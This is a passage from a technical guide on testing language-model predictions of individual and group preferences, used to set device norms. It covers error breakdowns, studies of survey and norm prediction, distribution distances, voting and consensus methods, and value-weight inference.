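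People may also be reluctant to have fixed norms. In Yan's study, the participants who wrote standing rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Most of these people avoided the kind of lasting permission that a device could create from a prediction. In their informal paper, Serramia and colleagues propose predicting each preference again after its norm has been in place for some time. If the prediction has changed, the device updates the norm, unless its confidence is low or the context is sensitive, in which case it asks the user.

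## Which people and questions are predicted well or badly

Thresholds depend on error rates, but an average error rate can be about right for most users and far too low for a few. Wu and colleagues' permission predictor, for example, was much less accurate for some users than for others. Designers would benefit from knowing in advance which people and questions will be hard to predict accurately.

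### Predicting later answers in a Dutch panel

The LISS panel is a group of Dutch households that answers surveys year after year. Jia and colleagues gave language models information about panel members from before 2023 and had the models predict the same people's answers from 2023 on. They ran two tasks, with 500 people each. In one, the models used people's answers to one-off surveys to predict their answers to the panel's regular questionnaires, which cover subjects such as health, work and religion. In the other, the models used answers to the regular questionnaires to predict answers to one-off surveys on topical subjects.

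The researchers described each person in four ways. The simplest listed 34 background facts, such as age, income bracket and household composition. Another added a summary GPT-5.4 wrote from the person's earlier answers. The remaining two also included the earlier answers most relevant to the new questions, selected by shared words or by similar meaning. As a baseline, GPT-5.4 answered each question 500 times without information about anyone. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched exactly.

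| Information | Regular: GPT-5.4 | Regular: Gemini 3 Flash | Regular: Claude Haiku 4.5 | Topical: GPT-5.4 | Topical: Gemini 3 Flash | Topical: Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8 | – | – | 44.5 | – | – |
| Background | 50.7 | 51.5 | 48.6 | 44.6 | 45.8 | 43.0 |
| Background and summary | 52.1 | 52.8 | 49.7 | 45.5 | 46.7 | 44.2 |
| Same, plus answers with shared words | 52.9 | 53.6 | 51.0 | 45.1 | 45.9 | 44.2 |
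| Same, plus answers with similar meaning | 53.1 | 53.4 | 51.0 | 45.2 | 46.2 | 44.3 |

Personal information raised exact matches by at most 5.8 points on the regular questionnaires and 2.2 on the topical surveys. The models improved much more at matching the overall distribution of answers. Even these results may be too favourable, because the researchers favoured people who had answered many questions.

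The predictions also understated the differences between people. On the regular questionnaires, the predicted answers had less than 70% of the variance of the real ones. When Jia and colleagues clustered people by their real answers and again by their predicted answers, the two sets of clusters had little in common. A designer therefore shouldn't fill gaps in a survey with such predictions and then use them to find neighbours for a collaborative filter.

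To find out where the models failed, the researchers measured how varied people's answers to each question were, from 0 if everyone gave the same answer to 1 if the answers were spread evenly over all the options. They also measured how rare each person's answers were, using the share of people who answered differently, averaged over that person's questions. One of the best predictors of the topical surveys scored about 0.75 on a version of F1, where 1 is the maximum, for people with common answers on questions with little variation, compared with 0.38 overall. Choosing a different language model changed exact matches by only about 3 points.

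Jia and colleagues then trained statistical models to predict whether GPT-5.4 would match a given answer. On the regular questionnaires, the best model was right 75.7% of the time, compared with about 53% for always predicting a match. The most useful predictor was how much people's answers varied, followed by the number of answer options and how rare the person's answers were.

Part of this pattern follows from the definitions. A rule that gives everyone the most common answer will do well on questions with little variation and badly for people with rare answers. Jia and colleagues left this rule out of their comparison because it requires other people's answers to the question, so their results can't show whether the personas worked better than the rule for unusual people. Ahn and colleagues found that language models mostly predict the average answer, which gives some reason to doubt that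 the personas did.

### Why a check by sex and age misses people with rare answers

Accuracy was nearly the same for men and women, for different age groups and for different types of household. Jia and colleagues summarized this with an index:

index = average over the groups of |group's accuracy / overall accuracy − 1|

With personal information, the index ranged from 0.007 to 0.022 on the regular questionnaires, so a typical group's accuracy was within about 2% of the overall figure. The index ranged from 0.021 to 0.032 on the topical surveys.

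Every such group includes people with rare answers, so comparing the groups hides the predictor's errors about them. Suppose a predictor is right 60% of the time for people with common answers and 20% of the time for people with rare ones. If 90 of 100 women and 90 of 100 men have common answers, accuracy is 56% for both sexes. The index is then 0, even though the predictor is three times as accurate for people with common answers as for people with rare ones.

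Like any badly predicted minority, these people raise the pooled PSD. To find them, a tester can sort people into bands by how rare their answers are and calculate the APD and PSD for each band. It is best to measure rarity on answers the device already has, so that the answers it has to predict don't also determine the bands. The device can also use this measure of rarity to decide whom to ask more often.

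### Predicting one evaluator at a time

He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONAJUDGE*, tried to predict the judgments of 32 annotators employed by chatbot developers to compare pairs of replies. In one task annotators chose the more helpful reply, in another the more harmless, and in both they could choose "neutral". Each task had 21 annotators with 100 judgments each. For each annotator, the researchers drew examples from 40 judgments and tested predictions on the other 60. They tried four language models, all now old, with one to eight examples.

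The table compares the average accuracy over all settings with simple rules, on pairs where at least two of the three annotators agreed.

| Predictor | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label of the three annotators | 79.8% | 76.7% |
| PersonaJudge | 49.0% | 52.7% |
| The person's own most frequent label | 50.2% | 46.4% |
| Most frequent label overall | 45.1% | 34.3% |

The majority label has an unfair advantage because it includes the label being predicted. A fairer rule would be to copy one other annotator's label, and its accuracy can be calculated from the table. On harmlessness, the majority label is wrong 20.2% of the time, always for the one annotator outvoted by the other two. Each split case produces one such error in three predictions, so the annotators split on 60.6% of cases and are unanimous on the other 39.4%. Another annotator chosen at random agrees with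 the person in every unanimous case and a third of the split ones, or 59.6% of the time overall. For helpfulness, the figure is 53.4%. Copying another annotator would have clearly beaten PersonaJudge on harmlessness and roughly matched it on helpfulness.

He and colleagues point out that when a person disagreed with the majority, which makes the majority label always wrong, PersonaJudge predicted the right label in 36.7% and 36.0% of cases. But random guessing among three labels would be right 33.3% of the time. There is better evidence of personalization in the fact that using the person's own examples instead of another annotator's raised accuracy by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness. With only one example, there was no advantage on harmlessness.

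On helpfulness, predictions were least accurate for people who often chose "neutral" (the correlation with accuracy was −0.89). On both tasks, accuracy was also lower for people who often disagreed with their colleagues. The annotators chose "neutral" 44% of the time on harmlessness and 31% on helpfulness. The language models predicted "neutral" at most 4% of the time without examples, and only 10% to 20% with them. A device with this weakness would create norms for people who have no clear preference. A tester can detect the weakness by comparing each person's share of neutral answers with the share of neutral predictions.

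One possible cause is that the researchers chose equal numbers of neutral and other examples where they could, so the examples didn't show how often each person was neutral. Giving the models this information might help, but He and colleagues didn't try it. They tested adding spoken explanations of the person's earlier judgments. Eight examples with explanations raised the accuracy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 48.2% to 58.1% on harmlessness and from 50.0% to 55.8% on helpfulness. Each explanation took the annotator about five minutes, while a judgment alone took about one. Records of mouse movements and clicks took no extra effort to collect, but adding them to the labels lowered average accuracy.

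### Questions nobody has answered

The topical surveys in the Dutch study are a fair test of how well the models predict answers to new questions, because the models saw nobody's answers to them. The descriptions helped little there, and adding people's most relevant earlier answers didn't improve GPT-5.4's or Gemini's predictions over the summary alone. Those answers probably had too little to do with the new subjects.

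If a model misjudges how people in general feel about a new item, that item has a high APD and a mean signed error far from zero. A tester can look for such items by withholding whole subjects from the model.

The form of a question helps predict whether GPT-5.4 will match a person's answer. When Jia and colleagues removed all information about how people had answered, their statistical models still predicted a match or mismatch correctly about 70% of the time. The models relied mainly on the number of options and the type of question. Yes-or-no questions were easier for GPT-5.4, partly because a guess between two options is more often right. A device could use such a statistical model to decide which new items to ask people about.

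It could also ask a small sample of users about each new item before predicting anyone else's answer. If the standard deviation between people is 0.7 on the scale from −1 to 1, the average of 50 people's answers has a standard error of about 0.1. That is precise enough to detect a large offset, but it doesn't predict who differs from the average.

### People with little or no history

A device may have only demographic facts about a new user. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) tested whether such facts help language models predict people's answers to 31 questions from the American part of the World Values Survey. They gave two small models up to eight facts about each person, including age, education, religion and income. Adding these facts changed the share of answers predicted exactly from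 37.0% to 36.6% for Llama-2-13B and from 39.1% to 39.8% for Qwen3-4B. Neither change was statistically significant.

Adding demographics hardly changed the results for most questions but changed a few a lot, and the largest changes by group tended to be in small groups. For people who had never had a job, Llama's matches fell from 39.2% to 30.6%. Demographics can therefore make predictions worse for a minority while leaving the average error unchanged. Comparing errors with and without the persona for each item and group reveals this. The larger models in the Dutch study predicted the regular questionnaires better when given background facts, so the result may not apply to current models.

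A few answers can be worse than none if the predictor relies on them too heavily. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aplaud*, fine-tuned a language model on many people's survey answers and then adjusted it separately for each person. They varied how much of each person's data the adjustment could use:

| Share of the person's data | Accuracy, gender and leadership survey | Accuracy, trust in science survey |
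|---|---|---|
| None (shared model) | 65.2% | 72.1% |
| 10% | 63.3% | 69.1% |
| 20% | 65.1% | 72.2% |
| 40% | 66.8% | 73.2% |
| 100% | 68.4% | 79.4% |

Li and colleagues put the typical amount of data at 20 to 40 answers per person, so a tenth of that is only two to four answers. The loss with so few answers is small and may be partly due to chance, but it occurred in both surveys. This suggests using the shared model for new users and switching to the personal one after they have answered enough questions. The tester can find when to switch by plotting the APD of both models against the number of known answers.

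### Preferences that change

A predictor that is accurate when tested can become less accurate later. Keswani and colleagues trained a model on each person's choices between kidney patients in one session and tested it on later sessions. Among the 153 people whose repeated answers and fitted models were both less stable than most people's, the error grew with the number of questions since training in three of four comparisons. This is evidence that their preferences changed, because constant inconsistency would make the error high from the start but wouldn't make it grow.

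The PSD helps to show how many people have changed. Suppose every prediction is initially off by 0.2. If a tenth of users then reverse their preferences and the predictions for them are off by 1.2, the APD rises to 0.3 and the PSD rises from 0 to 0.3. If instead every prediction becomes 0.1 worse, the APD also rises to 0.3 but the PSD stays at 0. The device has to find the people who changed in the first case, and should update everyone's norms in the second.

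*PersonaMem-v3* (2026) followed 1,554 cases of a user's sustained interest in a category of content. The user kept returning to the category in 77% of cases. Interest faded in 13%, and the paper recommends giving old evidence less weight in such cases. These figures are only a loose guide to norms, because people can lose interest in a subject without changing their minds about sharing data.

Researchers have tested remedies mainly in simulations. In *PREFER* (2026), a program that summarizes product reviews learned from feedback while a simulated user's main concern shifted from one product feature to another. Its estimates lagged behind the change, but a version that chose some of its material at random adapted better than one that didn't. *PEARL* (2026) simulated users, 75% of whom gradually reversed their preferences and then settled. By the tenth round, a method that had explored uncertain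 options more was 3.6 points ahead of one that always chose the option that seemed best.

A device that follows a norm without asking gets no feedback about whether the person's preference has changed. Predicting the preference again, as Serramia and colleagues propose, can't reveal a change if the prediction uses only old answers. So the device has to ask about a few settled norms, chosen at random. The tester can then use the answers to calculate the APD for different lengths of time since the person last answered.

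It also helps to report results by how much each person changes. *MEMOIR* (2026) does this for online shoppers, measuring changes in the types of product they review, their average ratings and how many of their items are new. According to the paper, its method may not help people whose preferences swing back and forth, because it assumes that preferences move in a consistent direction.

### Answers given in haste

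Evidence is mixed on whether response time can identify careless answers, which can make a good predictor look worse. Keswani and colleagues found that people who took longer on average gave slightly less stable answers, perhaps because they found the choices difficult. *ResponseRank* (2025) tested response time as a sign of how strongly people prefer one reply to another and found only a weak signal, even after accounting for each person's usual speed, so a device shouldn't discard an answer just because it was quick.

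*Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a more direct check by having users compare replies from a stronger and a weaker model. Attentive users should prefer the stronger model more often, while careless ones may choose at random. The method estimates each user's attentiveness from these choices and keeps only the attentive users' labels. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) instead adjusts for each annotator's estimated reliability. Its estimates ranged from 0.479 to 0.699 in a small group of annotators, so even selected annotators can differ considerably.

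But if reliability means agreement with other people, these methods will treat unusual preferences as carelessness. The device would then ignore the people it already predicts worst. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests tests that someone with rare but firm preferences would pass, such as whether they give the same answer at another time, with different wording or with the options in a different order.

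In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of replies twice, three days apart, and chose the same reply in 68% of 75 comparisons. Slight preferences were less consistent than strong ones, so the researchers tested their models only on strong ones. This gives more consistent labels but leaves out the cases nearest to a norm's thresholds, which are the hardest to decide. A tester should report the error with and without slight preferences.

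Haste can also bias answers in one direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether changes in a rater's state during a session systematically distort the labels. If people approve more readily as they tire, their later answers will be more favourable than the predictions, even if the predictor is right about what they want. A tester can check for this by plotting the mean signed error against each question's position in the session.

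### Breakdowns to run before trusting an average

Some people and questions are hard for any predictor, so each breakdown below should include the item median's error on the same cases.

| Break the errors down by | Warning sign | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Some people's APD is no better than the item median's | Ask these people instead of predicting |
| Rarity of the person's known answers | APD rises steeply in the rarest band | Collect more of their answers, and ask more often until the error falls |
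| Item, and variability of its answers | High APD, or signed errors mostly in one direction | Correct the offset, or ask about the item |
| Neutral answers and neutral predictions, for each person | Far fewer neutral predictions than neutral answers | Give the predictor the person's share of neutral answers, and test again |
| Subjects hidden from the predictor | The persona doesn't improve predictions | Ask a sample of users before making norms |
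| Number of known answers | The personal model does worse than the shared one | Use the shared model until the person has answered more |
| Time since the last answer | APD grows with time | Ask about some settled norms at random and update them |
| Position in the session | Signed error moves steadily in one direction | Shorten sessions and repeat some questions on another day |
| Sex, age and other demographic groups | APD differs between groups, or a persona makes one group's errors worse | Correct or remove the persona for that group |

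## Testing predictions meant for the norms of a group

A norm for a personal device only has to suit its owner, but some devices serve many people. *Multi-user Norm Consensus* (Serramia, Criado and Luck, 2024) gives the example of a care robot that can play music in the common room of a nursing home. Some residents like music and others want quiet, and the robot can't satisfy both. To choose a norm for the whole room, a designer may need the residents' average preference or the distribution of their preferences (the share of people who give each answer). A model can predict these accurately even if it is poor at predicting individual preferences.

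### Forecasting the average judgment

Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, tested how well language models predict what Americans consider appropriate. They combined 37 behaviors with 15 situations to get 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church. 555 Americans rated scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), giving about 40 ratings per scenario. Each model estimated the average rating of every scenario five times, and the researchers averaged the five estimates. They compared how far the model's estimates were from the real averages with how far each participant's ratings were.

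| Model | Average error | Participants with a larger error | Same, with the model's estimates rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The last column is the fairer comparison, since participants could only answer in whole numbers. GPT-4.5's error of 0.68 is equivalent to about 0.15 on the scale from −1 to 1. GPT-5 explained slightly more of the variation between scenarios than GPT-4.5 (91% against 89%) but had a larger average error. It was therefore better at ordering the scenarios, though worse at predicting their level.

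A few errors were large enough to reverse a norm. With cut-offs at −0.25 and 0.25 on the converted scale, norms based on GPT-4.5's estimates would prohibit reading in church and waving to a friend in one's own room, although participants on average found both appropriate. Strimling and colleagues suspect that participants thought of reading hymns and scripture, while the models treated reading as a distraction from the service.

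### Whether the comparison with people is fair

Each person's answer differs from the average for reasons that are hard to predict, but averaging everyone's answers cancels out these differences, so a model can predict the average without information about individuals. Its training data also suits this task, because many people wrote the text. For this reason, *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* assumes that a model's answers represent the average contributor to that text.

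The participants in the American study gave their own ratings, while the models tried to guess other people's. A participant who knows exactly what other people think of phone calls on buses, but dislikes them more, therefore counts as inaccurate. The averages had a typical standard error of 0.32 with about 40 ratings each, which implies that ratings of one scenario had a standard deviation of about 2 points (0.32 × √40). The typical participant would then be about 1.6 points from the average just because people disagree.

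By a rough calculation from these figures, the average rating of about seven people would be as close to the survey's average as GPT-4.5's estimate was. Matching a poll of seven people is useful, since asking a model is cheaper than polling them about each of 555 scenarios, but it is a more modest achievement than being more accurate than every participant.

Strimling and colleagues defend their comparison by arguing that people who rate appropriateness are mostly reporting their perception of a shared norm, so each rating estimates the same thing the model does. This is plausible for belching in church, but it doesn't apply to preferences such as whether the care robot should play music. A resident who wants quiet is stating their own preference, not misjudging what the other residents want. The researchers agree that a direct test would have people predict the average too.

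Even a perfect forecast of the average would miss the typical participant's own rating by about 1.6 points, or 0.36 on the scale from −1 to 1. So a designer can't use the high scores as evidence that the resulting norms suit each member of the group.

### When errors cancel

A designer could also predict each person's preference and average the predictions. How much this helps depends on whether the errors are independent. Suppose a device makes predictions for n people, each prediction has a typical error of 1, and the errors of any two people have a correlation of r. The earlier formula for the effective number of predictions works here too, and the error of the average is 1 divided by the square root of that number:

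error of the average = √( 1/n + (1 − 1/n) × r )

| People | r = 0 | r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.45 |

The average of 100 predictions is ten times as accurate as a single prediction if their errors are independent, but only about twice as accurate if the errors have a correlation of 0.2. At that correlation, adding more people can't reduce the error below √0.2, or about 0.45, times that of a single prediction. Errors become correlated when the predictor misjudges the item itself, for example by overestimating how much everyone likes music. The mean signed error for the item measures this shared error, so it matters more for a group norm than the APD does.

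The same formula applies to averaging the predictions of several language models. Strimling and colleagues found that the correlations between their four models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60. For instance, all four models rated kissing at the movies as acceptable, while participants were neutral on average. Chance errors in the survey averages make the models' errors look more alike than they are, but a rough calculation suggests that this adds only about 0.1 to the correlation. The average correlation is 0.49, so averaging four equally accurate models would reduce the error by about 21%, compared with 50% if their errors were independent.

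Different estimates don't guarantee independent errors. If the real average is 4, two models that estimate 7 and 8 disagree but are both too high. Douven (2026) makes this distinction in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, a study of 15 models' forecasts on 254 prediction-market questions, and expects averaging to help only to the extent that the models' errors are weakly correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) points out that research on AI forecasting has mostly measured accuracy, not whether different models make the same errors. *Wisdom from Diversity* found that in mixed groups of people and models, extra people added diversity while extra models added little new information. A designer who can collect a few more opinions should therefore probably ask people before adding another model.

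### Norms in 90 societies

*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) tested whether models can predict how norms differ between countries, which the American results don't show. It used ratings of 150 scenarios by more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro estimated each society's average rating of each scenario on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5.

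| Model | Correlation across scenarios, within a society | Correlation across societies, for one scenario | Estimated spread between societies, as a share of the real spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.33 | 47% |

The models were good at ranking behaviors by how acceptable a society finds them, but poor at ranking societies by how acceptable they find a given behavior. *How we Mapped the Unwritten Rules of Human Behavior Across 90 Societies* reports that ratings vary much more between behaviors than between societies, so a model can get a high correlation in every society by predicting which behaviors people find rude nearly everywhere.

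The models also estimated the differences between societies to be less than half as large as they were. After correcting for sampling noise in the survey, the estimated differences were still only 47% to 54% as large as the actual ones. A designer could restore the spread by doubling every estimated difference, but this would also double those in the wrong direction. For GPT-5, minimising the squared error would instead make the societies look even more alike, because it requires multiplying the estimated differences by about 0.55, the correlation (0.27) divided by the share of the spread that the estimates reproduced (0.49).

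The natural baseline is to predict each scenario's worldwide average for every society. The published spreads suggest that this would be off by about 0.5 points for a typical society, while the models were off by 0.68 to 0.93. Part of the models' error came from rating behavior as 0.19 to 0.64 points less acceptable, on average, than people did, which would make norms too strict. But after the researchers subtracted each society's offset, the models' average errors in the four world regions were still 0.59 to 0.97 points. A designer who has the survey would do better to use its worldwide averages, or the society's own average where there is one.

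The models also compared much less favourably with individuals than in the American study. In the typical society, GPT-5's estimates were closer to the average than those of 55% of respondents, and this share ranged from 5% to 94% across societies. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an average of 82%.

Accuracy depended on the behavior. GPT-5's correlation across societies was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but only 0.11 for reading the newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The models did better on behavior that people consider vulgar, perhaps because people write about such differences more explicitly. Prompts in the local language made the estimates slightly more accurate and the estimated differences between societies larger. But no model recovered the differences between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, in English or Arabic.

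When the prompt named no society, three models gave estimates closest to their own estimates for the United States, and Claude Opus 4.6 gave estimates closest to its own for Australia. A device that doesn't specify the country will therefore tend to follow a model's estimates of American or Australian norms. The models were also mostly poor at predicting changes over time. For 120 scenarios that a survey had covered about twenty years earlier, assuming that everything became more acceptable would give the right direction of change 56% of the time. Gemini was right 65% of the time, but the other three models were right less than 56% of the time.

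The survey used convenience samples, and about 70% of respondents were students, so its averages may not represent whole countries. The sampling probably doesn't explain the weak correlations, because asking GPT-5 specifically about university students hardly improved its match with the students' answers.

### Comparing whole distributions

A correct average can still lead to a bad norm if the predictor underestimates how much people disagree. In this invented example, two models predict what nursing-home residents think of music in the common room:

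| Answer | Real share | Prediction A | Prediction B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| −0.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0 | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 60% | 10% |
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| **Average** | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| **Between-person spread** | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.95 |
| **Total variation distance** | | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| **Jensen–Shannon divergence** | | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| **Wasserstein distance** | | 0.60 | 0.15 |

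Prediction A has exactly the right average, but it wrongly suggests that nobody minds the music, when 30% of residents completely reject it. Using this prediction with a permission threshold of 0.25, the robot would play music, and its designer would see no reason to ask anyone. Prediction B has the wrong average but shows that residents disagree about the music.

The last three rows measure how far the predicted shares are from the real ones. The simplest measure, total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answers in common.

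Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both distributions with the midpoint between them. If p is the real share of an answer, q is the predicted share and m is the average of the two, then

divergence = ½ × sum of p × log₂(p/m) + ½ × sum of q × log₂(q/m)

This measure also runs from 0 to 1, and an answer with a share of zero adds nothing to its sum. Some software uses natural logarithms, which lower the maximum to 0.69, or reports the square root, so a report should specify the version used.

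Both measures ignore how far apart the answers are. If everyone answers 1, predicting 0.5 for everyone and predicting −1 for everyone both get the worst possible score. Wasserstein distance accounts for this by measuring the smallest average distance answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. It is 0.5 for the first prediction and 2 for the second. On an ordered scale, a tester can calculate it by taking the share of people at or below each answer in both distributions, multiplying the absolute difference between the two shares by the gap to the next answer, and adding up the results. To turn prediction B into the real distribution, 10% of the answers have to move from −1 to 0.5, so the distance is 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15.

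Wasserstein distance also has the same units as the APD, and for the same people the measures always fall in this order:

error of the average ≤ Wasserstein distance ≤ APD

The APD compares each prediction with the answer of the person it was made for, while the Wasserstein distance pairs predictions with answers in whichever way makes the differences smallest. When only averages are compared, predictions that are too high can also cancel out those that are too low. Suppose Ruth rejects music completely, Tom approves completely, and a model predicts the opposite for each. The APD is 2, but the other two measures are 0. This error doesn't matter if the robot needs one norm for both of them, but it makes the model useless for their personal devices.

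Language models often produce distributions that are too narrow, as they did for the Dutch panel. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026), a study of how people react when someone breaks a social norm, found that the models' answers were more concentrated than people's, which were spread evenly over the levels of intensity.

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested 45 models on predicting the distribution of a group's answers in 20 datasets. The score is based on total variation distance, with 100 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than giving every answer the same share. Applied to a single question, this formula would give prediction A a score of −100 and prediction B a score of 75. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below 0. All the models are now old, and scores rose with model size, so newer ones may do better.

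Hu and colleagues also found that instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, improved predictions on questions where people mostly agree but worsened them on questions that divide people. Testers should therefore score the two kinds of question separately, because an average could hide poor results on the divisive questions, where a designer most needs to know how many people object.

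How a designer asks for the distribution also matters. Running a chatbot many times and counting its answers can produce too little variety. Hu and colleagues got better results by having instruction-tuned models state the percentage for each answer than by reading the probabilities the models assigned to each one. *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also reports that simple changes to prompts reduce the lack of variety. Its tests included 144 moral scenarios rated by a representative American sample.

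### Predicting how a group would vote

Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, tested individual and group predictions on the same data. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers had made 8,719 choices between pairs of policy proposals. The 67 proposals came from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. The researchers fine-tuned six language models on half of the participants and predicted the choices of the other half from facts such as age, education and political views. The best model, LLaMA-2, predicted 76.7% of the choices correctly and GPT-3.5 predicted 70.4%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

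The researchers compared the models with a rule that people always choose proposals from the candidate who matches their politics. When left-wing participants chose a proposal from Lula's programme, the rule was right 71% of the time and the models at least 80%. A stronger baseline would be to predict the proposal that other participants chose more often.

Gudiño and colleagues measured the group's preferences by calculating each proposal's win rate, the share of its comparisons that it won. They then tested how well a small sample could reproduce the win rates of all 267 people. Win rates from a random 5% of participants, about 13 people, explained roughly 30% of the variation in the full group's win rates. Adding a model's predictions for some of the other participants raised this to about 75%. With a 25% sample, adding predictions raised it by only 7 to 10 percentage points.

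One would expect this pattern if the models' errors are partly shared. Chance error shrinks as the sample grows, but a model's misjudgment of a proposal doesn't. At some sample size, predicted voters therefore stop improving the estimate and may make it worse. Combining the models by majority vote worked no better than using a single one, which also suggests shared errors. All six models predicted liberals and college-educated participants more accurately than others, so replacing real votes with predicted ones could represent some groups better than others.

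The voting method can limit the harm from prediction errors. *Generative AI voting* (2026) used more than 50,000 language-model voters to imitate people in 363 real elections. The models' choices were more consistent with people's in simple majority elections than with ballots that ask for more detailed preferences. Results were fairer with proportional methods such as equal shares, which gives each voter an equal part of a budget and funds projects whose supporters can jointly pay for them. The benefit was largest for people likely to abstain. This supports using predictions to fill in for missing voters, but a proportional method can't restore a minority's views if the model predicts that people in the minority agree with everyone else.

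### Finding a norm that everyone accepts

The consensus method that Serramia, Criado and Luck proposed in 2024 permits an action only under conditions in which every user approves of it, and prohibits it only under conditions in which every user rejects it. If users disagree, the method makes no norm rather than averaging their preferences.

In one example, three co-workers meet in a room with a smart assistant. Anna approves of sharing files but not voice recordings. Ben approves of sharing files, and Claire approves of sharing anything as long as the assistant notifies her. The method first extends each general preference to more specific cases, unless the person has stated an exception, as Anna has. Ben's approval of sharing files therefore also covers voice recordings. The method then looks for the most general combination of conditions that all three approve. The resulting norm permits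 the assistant to share files other than voice recordings if it notifies people.

The method takes the preferences as given, and each is an approval, a rejection or unknown. If a predictor supplies them, a single error can change the norm for everyone:

| Error | Resulting norm |
|---|---|
| None | Share files other than voice recordings, with notification |
| Anna's objection to voice recordings is missing | Share all files, with notification |
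| Claire seems to approve of sharing files without notification | Share files other than voice recordings, without notification |
| Ben seems to reject sharing files | No permission to share files |

For a personal norm, leaving a preference blank is usually safe because the device can ask the user. Here, Anna's objection is missing because the prediction was too uncertain to count, and the method fills the gap with her general approval of sharing files, which leads to a false permission. A designer could prevent this by marking uncertain exceptions as questions for the user before looking for a consensus.

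How often such errors change the norm depends on the group's size and on whether the errors are shared. Suppose five people each have a clear preference about one action, and the predictor reverses each preference 10% of the time:

| Real preferences | Outcome | Independent errors | Completely shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five approve | Permission lost | 41% | 10% |
| Four approve, one objects | False permission | 6.6% | 0% |
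| All five object | False permission | 0.001% | 10% |

If prediction errors are independent, requiring unanimity mostly causes lost permissions, because one false objection is enough to block the norm. In a group of 20 who all approve, the permission would be lost 88% of the time. Shared errors cause fewer lost permissions, but they can lead the device to permit something that everyone rejects. Requiring unanimity doesn't prevent this, because the predictor is wrong about the action itself and so makes the same mistake about everyone.

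For larger groups, Serramia and colleagues suggest relaxing the requirement so that only a minimum number of users must approve a norm. Their version would let the device act when some preferences are unknown, but would still exclude conditions that anyone rejects. Letting a majority overrule objectors would require a further change, which would reduce the harm from wrongly predicted objections but increase the harm from missed ones.

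The method is fast enough to test directly. In simulations with 100 conditions and five users, it found a consensus in about 0.04 seconds on a laptop. A tester can run it on each group's real preferences and again on the predicted ones, then count the permissions and prohibitions that appear in only one of the two results. Real households or teams are best for this test because people who live or work together may share unusual preferences, and the predictor could then make the same mistake about all of them.

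## Testing predictors used to infer values or to train a system

The consensus method combines people's approvals and rejections without using the reasons behind them. Other researchers try to infer those reasons by estimating how much weight a person gives to goods such as privacy and convenience. A device with Ruth's weights could predict her preference on an item that nobody has answered, and could give her the reason it prohibited something. But the inferred weights can be wrong even if they predict all her known choices.

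### What a value learner produces

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, split the task in two. The learner needs a score for each option on each value, which they call the grounding. It also needs the person's weights, which can't be negative and add up to 1. An option's overall score is then a weighted sum:

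overall score = sum, over the values, of weight × score on that value

In their example, a driver can take a short route through a congested city centre or a slightly slower motorway. The city route scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, and the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. If efficiency counts twice as much as sustainability, the totals are −5.6 and −5.4, so the driver takes the motorway. But "twice as much" means little unless the scales are specified. Measuring fuel in units twice as large would halve the sustainability scores, and the same weights would then favour the city route (−4.6 against −4.8).

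### Why correct predictions can hide wrong weights

Suppose Ruth's weight on privacy is w, which leaves 1 − w for convenience. Option A scores 3 on privacy and 1 on convenience, while option B scores 1 and 2. The totals are:

A: 3w + (1 − w) = 1 + 2w

B: w + 2 × (1 − w) = 2 − w

A has the higher total whenever w is above 1/3. If Ruth chooses A, an estimate of 0.4 for w and an estimate of 0.9 both predict her choice correctly. But they lead to different predictions when she chooses between option C, which scores 2 and 1, and option D, which scores 1 and 4. C's total is 1 + w and D's is 4 − 3w, so C is higher only if w is above 0.75. Ruth should therefore choose D if w is 0.4 and C if it is 0.9. A tester could collect a thousand choices like the one between A and B, find that an estimate predicts all of them correctly, and still not know whether Ruth would choose C or D.

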